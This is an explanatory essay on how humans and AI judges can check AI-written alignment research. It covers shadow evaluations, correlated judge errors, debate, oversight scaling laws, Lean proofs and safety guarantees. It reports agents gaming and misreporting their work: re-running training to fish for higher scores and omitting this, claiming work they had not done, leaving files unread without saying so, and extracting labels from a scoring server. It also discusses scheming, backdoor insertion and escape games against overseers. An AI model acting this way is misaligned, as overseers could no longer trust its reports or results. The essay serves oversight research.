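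Forecasts of serious harm are also the least likely to be tested, because a developer will probably retrain the model or cancel the release if the simulation predicts something alarming. A limited release can provide some evidence at lower risk. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, then restricted its use for a time and monitored it for misbehaviour. This approach works for harms that people can notice and stop while they are still small.

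## Human and AI review of research that has no objective score

OpenAI could check its forecasts by counting how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved after release. But a reviewer has to read a study to judge whether its question is sensible, its data are suitable and its results support its conclusion, because counting can't settle these questions.

### Open-ended research by AI agents

Conference reviewers usually judge machine learning papers, and they are not very consistent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, each would reject about half of the papers the other accepts. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only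 the ones that were accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result. The authors had worked on the question for months, and the agent could not find their answer online. One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate budget for graphics processors.

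The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of hours of experiments. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on data shifts rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

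Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But the faults they described were basic, and GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when the researchers gave it the second question. Newer models may do better, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees, although the tasks came from Epoch's ordinary work, not alignment research.

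### Why overstatement is worse than failure

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test. This one had a score, but the agents' written reports were just as informative. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They had never seen the paper describing it, had no internet access, and could each use 3,000 hours of GPU time. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% when the researchers accounted for its slower training and excluded improvements that the task did not permit. Claude Fable 5 achieved almost none of the gain.

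Both reports made the results look better than they were. The agents repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The reports also presented old ideas as new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it.

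An agent that fails and reports the failure wastes money but doesn't mislead anyone. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 projects and reports every result truthfully. The laboratory can rely on all 20 successes. If the agent were half as capable, the laboratory could still rely on all 10 of its successes. But if the agent also claims success in half of its 80 failures, the laboratory will receive 60 reports of success, of which only a third are true. The laboratory then depends on the reviewer to catch the false ones. A reviewer who accepts all the true claims and catches 90% of the false ones will let 4 false claims through, so 83% of the accepted results will be true.

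AI agents seem to make false claims often when they do difficult research. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, nearly all from US national laboratories. An author of each original paper chose the direction and listed the conditions that a successful follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 follow-ups met all of them, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 cases the follow-up did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done.

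A single violation was enough to fail the check. Results varied widely between agents, with GPT-6 Astra passing on 11 of its 15 papers and six of the nine agents passing on none. Serious overstatement is much rarer in everyday programming. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Everyday tasks are probably easier, and an agent that succeeds has no failure to hide. If that explains the difference, agents will overstate their results most often on the hardest problems, where reviewers are also least able to notice.

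Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their experiments. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Because the main agent was instructed to check its helper agents' work, it caught five false or invented results before they reached the final papers. GPT-5.6 Sol honestly reported a negative result in this study but did not report its repeated runs in Epoch's. One difference is that Epoch's agents had a score to raise, which may explain why they behaved worse, though both studies are too small to establish this.

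### When AI judges make the same mistakes

People cannot review everything agents produce, so developers will want AI systems to do much of the reviewing. An AI reviewer may not read all the material. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. The agent left some files unopened in two thirds of the runs, and in about four fifths of those it did not tell the user. Agents that overstated their reading missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file. Developers can catch this fault fairly easily by comparing the review with a log of the files the agent opened.

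It is harder to catch a mistake that the reviewer would have made too. A developer might add a second AI judge, but the benefit depends on whether the two judges miss the same errors. If each judge misses a fraction m of errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss the same error is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of false claims. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, they miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%, so the second judge catches about a third of what the first one missed. With the 40 false claims in the example above, an accepted result would be right 98% of the time with independent judges and 89% of the time with correlated ones.

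There is good evidence that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a set of questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same developer. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those models had different developers and designs.

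A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and it rejects a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. This is a problem for supervising a more capable model, because the judge penalises the model for correct answers to questions the judge would have got wrong.

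Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models are beyond what their accuracy explains. If c is how often the models agree and e is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, the similarity is

(c − e)/(1 − e)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance, since both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and they are wrong together on 5.5% of the questions. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer.

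Nine judges then marked written answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this came from accuracy, since capable judges resemble capable models, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues corrected for it. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models to be right 67% of the time. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes.

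The results of Lee and colleagues call for caution because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, also received the best scores. The scientists' specific conditions left less room for favouritism than a general question about quality would have. The judge also marked each paper four times, which reduces random errors but doesn't reveal flaws it consistently misses.

Larger panels help surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the example above used the top of the range. The formula that corrects for similar tests also gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

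k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.39). When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation between the judges.

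Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some answers counted as the judges' errors are minority opinions. Human annotators often disagree too, but the same calculation gave them 5.8 independent votes, so their errors overlapped less. All three studies used short questions with fixed answers, and none of them measured the correlation for judgements about research, which could be higher or lower. Human reviewers also share assumptions with others in their field, so replacing the models with people would not make the errors independent.

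Adding a different kind of evidence is a more promising remedy. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where a panel's agreement is unreliable and sends risky acceptances for checking against sources. When the panel's vote is close, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) adds a signal that does not come from a language model. This signal could help with disputed cases, but it would not correct a mistake the whole panel makes.

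A check also has to be independent of the work it examines. In one project that Lee and colleagues audited, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then based its completeness check on that program's list instead of the original plan, and the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. More AI reviewers could have read that report and agreed with it, but comparing the runs with the plan would have revealed the four missing experiments.

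### Critique and debate

AI critique makes a reviewer's job easier by identifying possible errors to check. Finding an error in 10,000 lines of code may take days, but if a model flags line 412 for deleting the wrong file, a person can check that in a minute. Leike had this kind of help in mind when he argued that people with AI assistance could evaluate alignment research.

The shadow evaluations tested critique realistically by requiring the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not show that every other approach would fail. But the AI reviews listed serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They narrowed their claims and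 added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They also relied too much on a more lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Critique can therefore find faults with little effort, but someone still has to decide which ones are fatal, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents did this poorly.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each round is meant to narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. If the honest debater can say which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on, ten rounds will leave a single step, which the judge can check without understanding the rest.

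This depends on the honest debater being able to find the error. A dishonest debater may build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate, even though both can tell that the conclusion is suspicious. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true and does not have to find the false one. If the prover disputes an estimate, the debate moves to that smaller claim.

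Suppose the main claim is true only if 100 smaller claims are all true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the main claim, even if the estimator can't identify which smaller claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent.

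The main condition is stability, which means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. The argument with 100 claims fails this condition. Raising the estimate for each claim from 99% to 99.9% would change the result from 37% to about 90%, and few estimators could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on every step in a long chain being correct. Some alignment arguments may have this form, such as those in which several separate experiments support the same conclusion, but the theorem doesn't show that important ones do. The theorem also assumes that the judge is right about the small claims that end the debate.

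Experiments with debate have given mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped judges who could not see the text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Research reviewers can lack both information and ability. They don't have time to read every log, though debaters could quote from the logs, and they may fail to see why an experiment does not support its conclusion.

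### As the gap in ability grows

Critique and debate are forms of scalable oversight, which helps a weaker supervisor judge the work of a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well such methods work as the gap in ability grows. It treats oversight as a game between a guard and a usually stronger opponent that tries to get past it. The paper studies four such games. In the first two, the guard judges a debate or looks for a backdoor, a hidden harmful function, in a program. The third is the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer among them, and the fourth simulates an AI system trying to escape from its developer.

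They rated the players with the Elo system, which is best known from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. The researchers examined how each side's rating in a game depends on the model's general ability. In debate, more capable judges did better on most sets of questions, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped attackers much more than guards, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked.

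Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight of an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game. The rates were lower for stronger opponents. Even the debate figure is not very reassuring, since a judge guessing at random would pick the right side of a single debate half the time.

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the opponent is 400 points ahead and general ability translates directly into skill at the game. If the rules favour neither side, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points would each succeed 24% of the time, or 6% together, so nesting lowers the success rate. If the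 rules give the supervisor a 400-point advantage, oversight succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two and 52% with four. Intermediate models help only if the method favours the supervisor, and adding too many reduces the benefit.

The exact percentages should not be applied to alignment research, because the models were playing roles, people would have noticed many of the backdoors, and the measure of general ability came from a public ranking based on users' preferences. The differences between games are more informative. A developer who has shown that debate works well on factual questions can't assume that the same supervisor will find sabotage in code, and would have to measure how each side improves on that task.

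### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike and OpenAI based their 2022 plans on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Checking is clearly easier than solving for some problems. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers to confirm a factorisation that took months to find, and a computer can check a formal proof. Wen and colleagues also found their agents' methods quick to check, but they had an answer key.

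Lee and colleagues show how quick checking can be even without an objective score. The agents took 14.4 hours on average to produce a paper, and the AI judge needed about 28 minutes to evaluate it. But the judge had a list of conditions that an expert on that particular question had helped to write and correct. With that list, the judge mostly had to compare the paper with its code and records. The harder judgement, about what would count as good evidence, had already been made. The conditions were also necessary but not sufficient, so a paper could meet all of them and still be wrong.

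Without such a list, checking can be slow. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because each needed days of review by an expert on the exact question. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science, now that agents can propose so many ideas. Validation can be a bottleneck even if checking an idea is easier than having it. If an agent produces 100 papers in the time an expert takes to review five, most will go unread or receive a much weaker check.

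Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic about fuzzy tasks, where they expect people to overlook some errors however much time they have. A critic can help if it points to something the reviewer will recognise as a mistake, but not if the reviewer has the wrong idea of what a mistake looks like.

A reviewer can reject a paper after finding one serious flaw, but accepting it requires confidence that it has none. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers may already be better at judging research than agents are at producing it, and that the reviewers' verdicts could help train better research agents. They acknowledge that the evidence is one-sided. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejected everything would have had the same record.

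Training agents against such a reviewer would also give them more chances to get a flawed paper accepted. Suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of flawed papers, and an agent keeps submitting new flawed versions. If the verdicts are independent, the reviewer will accept at least one of ten versions 65% of the time. The agents in the shadow evaluations went through many rounds of review without getting an acceptance from the strictest reviewer, which is encouraging, but nobody had trained them to get one. To find out how far an acceptance can be trusted, researchers would need to give the reviewer a mixture of sound and flawed papers, then count how many flawed ones it accepts and how many sound ones it rejects. Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues could do this with their agents' work, because none of the papers met the experts' standards.

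## Mathematical proof and estimates from a model's internals

Formal proofs are much easier to review than research papers because they are written in a language that a computer can check. Readers have to understand the statement being proved and trust the program that checks the proof, but they don't have to trust the author or follow the argument.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics, with a built-in proof checker. A user states a theorem and then writes a proof of it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and derives 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the user had written 2(m + n + 1) instead, the kernel would reject the proof.

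Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement to be proved is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. It therefore makes no difference how the proof was found, and an AI agent can submit thousands of bad proofs without misleading anyone.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every input at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the negative even numbers. The zeta function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis,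 checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Nobody had to read those pages to know that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had made four checks:

- The statement was the right one. It came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had carefully vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described the work behind it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
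- The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof was valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Finding the proof took months of work and checking it took about a day, so this is a clear case where evaluating research is easier than producing it.

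A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), a Lean developer recalls that he had not yet seen an agent try this without being told to. The worry was still reasonable, since the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did extract correct labels from their scoring server.

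Using several checkers reduces the risk, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in all of them. One of the newer checkers, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method cannot accept a false theorem. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under close human supervision. The guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the two checkers are not completely independent. A fault in the software that compiles con-leche could also cause errors, so the developers made a second version in another language. Con-leche checked all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

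### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this mistake in a two-line statement, but other statements depend on far more code. A recent formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones.

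Some formal proofs also establish less than a reader might assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have thought the main theorem had been checked.

This problem is much worse in alignment because nobody has a formal statement of "this model is honest". Defining honesty as giving only true answers would require a formal definition of truth for everything a user could ask. Defining it as never asserting what the model believes to be false would require a definition of belief in terms of the network's weights, and no such definition exists.

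The developer could instead prove a claim about a proxy, for example that a model with a reason to lie never contradicts the answer it gives when it has no such reason. This would eliminate sampling error but not measurement error, since a model that told the same falsehood both times would satisfy the theorem.

Another option is to use an AI judge to define the behavior. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could be defined as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code has bugs. This definition is mathematically precise because GPT-4 is a fixed program. But a proof that the event is rare would show only that GPT-4 rarely reports bugs, which might be because it misses them.

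### Proofs about ordinary code

Engineers can prove useful properties of ordinary software, including the programs that train and test models. Researchers have also proved narrow properties of tiny neural networks, but nobody can currently prove that an AI agent will behave safely in the real world.

Proofs about software used to take too much work for most projects. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the system, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. AI models can now write many of these proofs. Langley used them to help build a program in Lean that decompresses files, and concluded that the models could make this style of programming far more practical.

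Amazon already uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model of the software. Because the proofs apply only to the model, the engineers also run tests to compare it with the code that customers use.

A laboratory could use similar methods to prove that its monitoring program examines every action before an agent carries it out, or that agents cannot read the held-out test questions. This would remove only the ways of cheating that the specification covers. Proving that the scoring server never sends out a label would not have stopped the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment, because they could work out the labels from their scores. To prevent this, the specification would have to limit what agents could infer from the scores.

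The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this can't replace work on AI safety. That seems right, because a correct monitoring program could still pass every action to a judge that fails to recognise sabotage.

### Proofs about a small network

A trained network is also a program, but its weights do not come with an explanation of what they do. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to work out such an explanation and turn it into a proof. Their networks, each with one layer and about 8,300 weights, take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

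There are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run a network on all of them and prove its exact accuracy. Each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64. Checking every input is impossible for a language model, because each position can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens.

To find a shorter proof, the researchers examined how the networks work. A network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copies the number it attends to most. The researchers proved that if a network correctly handles certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also correctly handle related inputs with four, so the proof has far fewer cases to check. Where they had no explanation for part of the network, the proof had to assume that part behaved in the most harmful way possible.

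| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group similar cases together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The 95.3% figure is a proven lower bound on accuracy, not a statistical estimate. But it allows failures on up to 4.7% of inputs, while the actual failure rate is below 0.1%. It would not help a developer worried about one failure in a million. A random sample of a few thousand inputs would estimate average accuracy much more precisely, though without certainty.

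Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of small errors as the main obstacle to scaling the method. Suppose a network has 100 unexplained parts, each of which can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof that cannot rule out the worst case must allow for a total of 1. In a deep network, this allowance can grow so large that the guaranteed accuracy falls to almost zero.

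Researchers have since extended the approach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a general way to test explanations of how a network works, because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound. AI agents could now help find proofs by trying many more strategies than the 102 that Gross and colleagues constructed. But making proofs easier to find does not by itself solve the problem of accumulating errors, since there may be no short reason why the errors in a particular network cancel.

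### Estimates computed from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies alignment theory, accepts less certainty in return for more useful numbers. Its researchers try to estimate from a network's structure how often it will behave in a given way. They assume that parts of the network are independent unless they find a reason to think otherwise.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, while observing a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples. But if the same hidden trigger causes all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million,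 a trillion times higher. A model that misbehaves deliberately might well have such a trigger, so the method is useful for alignment only if it can detect when the conditions share a cause.

Wu and Hilton tested early methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often each model would choose a particular next word when given random text of a certain kind. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and they limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model. To get reference values, they ran each model about four billion times. A word with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest words were uncertain.

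One method recorded the model's internal activity just before it chose a word, and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are independent, any first part can occur with any second part, so the 65,536 records give about four billion combinations. The estimated probability of the target word is the share of combinations that would produce it. This method worked better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the target word, worked better still.

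Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that don't need to find an input that triggers the behavior, because a search could fail completely if a model misbehaved only after a secret password. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later found that a search often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero. It also found that methods that don't search for one tend to estimate too high, because uncorrelated parts of a model's activity may still depend on each other.

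ARC then turned to simpler networks with random weights, where it could prove more. In Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, the networks are multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through a simple function. The usual function replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is

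1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40

A calculation gives this exactly, while random sampling would need about 21,000 samples for a standard error of 1%. Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow exact bell curves. The method therefore carries the averages, the correlations and a limited number of corrections from one layer to the next, without running the network on any input.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did particularly well on rare events. With the computation needed for N samples, they could sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100N) to within 30%, even though N samples would most likely contain no example of the event. The software often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not optimised it for their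 hardware.

Wu and colleagues also proved that their method beats sampling on sufficiently wide networks, but the theorem concerns the average error over random weights, so it does not guarantee the estimate for any one network. More importantly, the method does not yet work on trained networks. Training creates particular connections that the method does not track, and any dangerous behaviour would presumably be in those connections. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step, from random to trained networks, will be much harder.

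ARC hopes eventually to produce an explanation of a network during training, using no more compute than the training itself. The explanation could be as large as the network and make no sense to people, as could a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike a Lean proof that passes the kernel's check, which establishes its statement, an estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong even if every calculation is correct.

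If the method worked on large trained models, it could reveal dangerous behaviour that never appeared in a test, but it would still need a formal definition of that behaviour. ARC proposes a "catastrophe detector" built from AI models, and acknowledges that a more capable model could fool it. In that case, even a precise estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would be far below the true rate of catastrophes.

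### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a much more ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

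For a warehouse robot, the world model would describe how the robot and the people around it can move, and the specification might require the robot to stay at least a metre away from anyone. The world model can allow for every movement a person could physically make, so it does not have to predict exactly where each person will go. If the robot keeps its distance in all those cases, the guarantee covers whatever movements people actually make.

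The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If M is the event that the world model is wrong in some way that matters, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(M)

Suppose the verifier limits the first term to one in a million, but the world model has a 1% chance of leaving out something important, such as a wet floor that lengthens the robot's stopping distance. The overall bound is then slightly above 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

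Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even with such rules, a developer could not collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that modelling human biology well enough for one kind of proposal would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

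Some supporters reply that the limited use of formal methods so far is a poor guide to their future use, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics. They were right about the improvement in mathematics, since a 17-million-line proof would have seemed absurd in 2024. But the critics' main doubts were about the world model and the specification. The Riemann hypothesis needs neither, because its subject matter is completely defined, unlike the effects of an agent that sends emails and runs laboratory equipment.

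Researchers are now trying to get AI systems to learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a simplified, formal version of its environment as it learns, with a measure of how much the simplification leaves out. This would make uncertainty about the world model easier to quantify. However, if the agent estimates that measure from its own experience, the estimate may not hold in situations it has never encountered. Yu's review, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe, since errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way it carries out a plan.

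For now, such guarantees are realistic only where people have designed the environment or can describe it conservatively, as in a board game, a communication protocol or a machine with a few moving parts. The agents that worry developers most operate in much less restricted environments.

### Theorems about oversight

Automated mathematics may help alignment sooner by proving theorems about oversight methods, which do not require a model of the whole world. For example, the theorem about prover–estimator debate shows that an honest debater can win under certain conditions. Researchers could ask agents to prove the same result under weaker conditions or to find a case where it fails. Lean would check any proof, so a laboratory could run thousands of attempts, and reviewers would have no extra work until one succeeded.

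The reviewers would then have to examine the statement. Experts had vetted the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge released his proof, but a theorem about a new oversight method would need new definitions, perhaps written by the agent that proves it. An agent rewarded for finished proofs could choose definitions that make the theorem easy. It might even choose contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, and Lean would accept the proof. Requiring the agent to prove that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions would catch the contradiction but would not show that the example resembles a real debate.

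Researchers need experiments to find out whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real models. Suppose a theorem guarantees that honest debaters win if the judge is wrong about no more than 1% of the small claims that end a debate. Researchers could measure the judge's error rate on such claims, which is easier than checking the answer to a question nobody can solve. By the rule of three, about 300 correct judgements in a row would support the 1% limit.

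But the claims in that test would have to come from debates in which one side tried hard to deceive the judge. A dishonest debater will steer the argument towards claims that the judge often gets wrong. A judge who is wrong about 1% of randomly chosen claims could therefore be wrong about most of the claims that decide debates.

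## Combining many results into one judgement of safety

Before releasing a model, a developer may have benchmark scores, audits, forecasts, expert reviews and perhaps a few proofs. No single result is enough to judge whether the model is safe, so somebody has to weigh them together. Bowkis and colleagues call the resulting judgement an overall safety assessment. It estimates how likely the model is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. It can be a structured argument, a risk report or one person's opinion.

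One argument is that if AI agents do most of the research behind an overall safety assessment, the assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong. This could happen even if the agents are not scheming, because honest mistakes would be enough.

### One generation certifying the next

The plan they examine resembles Leike's and Carlsmith's proposals. Developers begin with Agent 0, which they have confirmed is not scheming. Many copies of it work with human researchers to align a more capable successor, Agent 1, and to gather evidence about whether Agent 1 is aligned. If the assessment is favourable enough, the developers release Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2, and so on, with agents doing more of the research in each generation. If every step is small enough for the current agent to handle, developers could eventually align a superintelligence that people could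 not have assessed alone.

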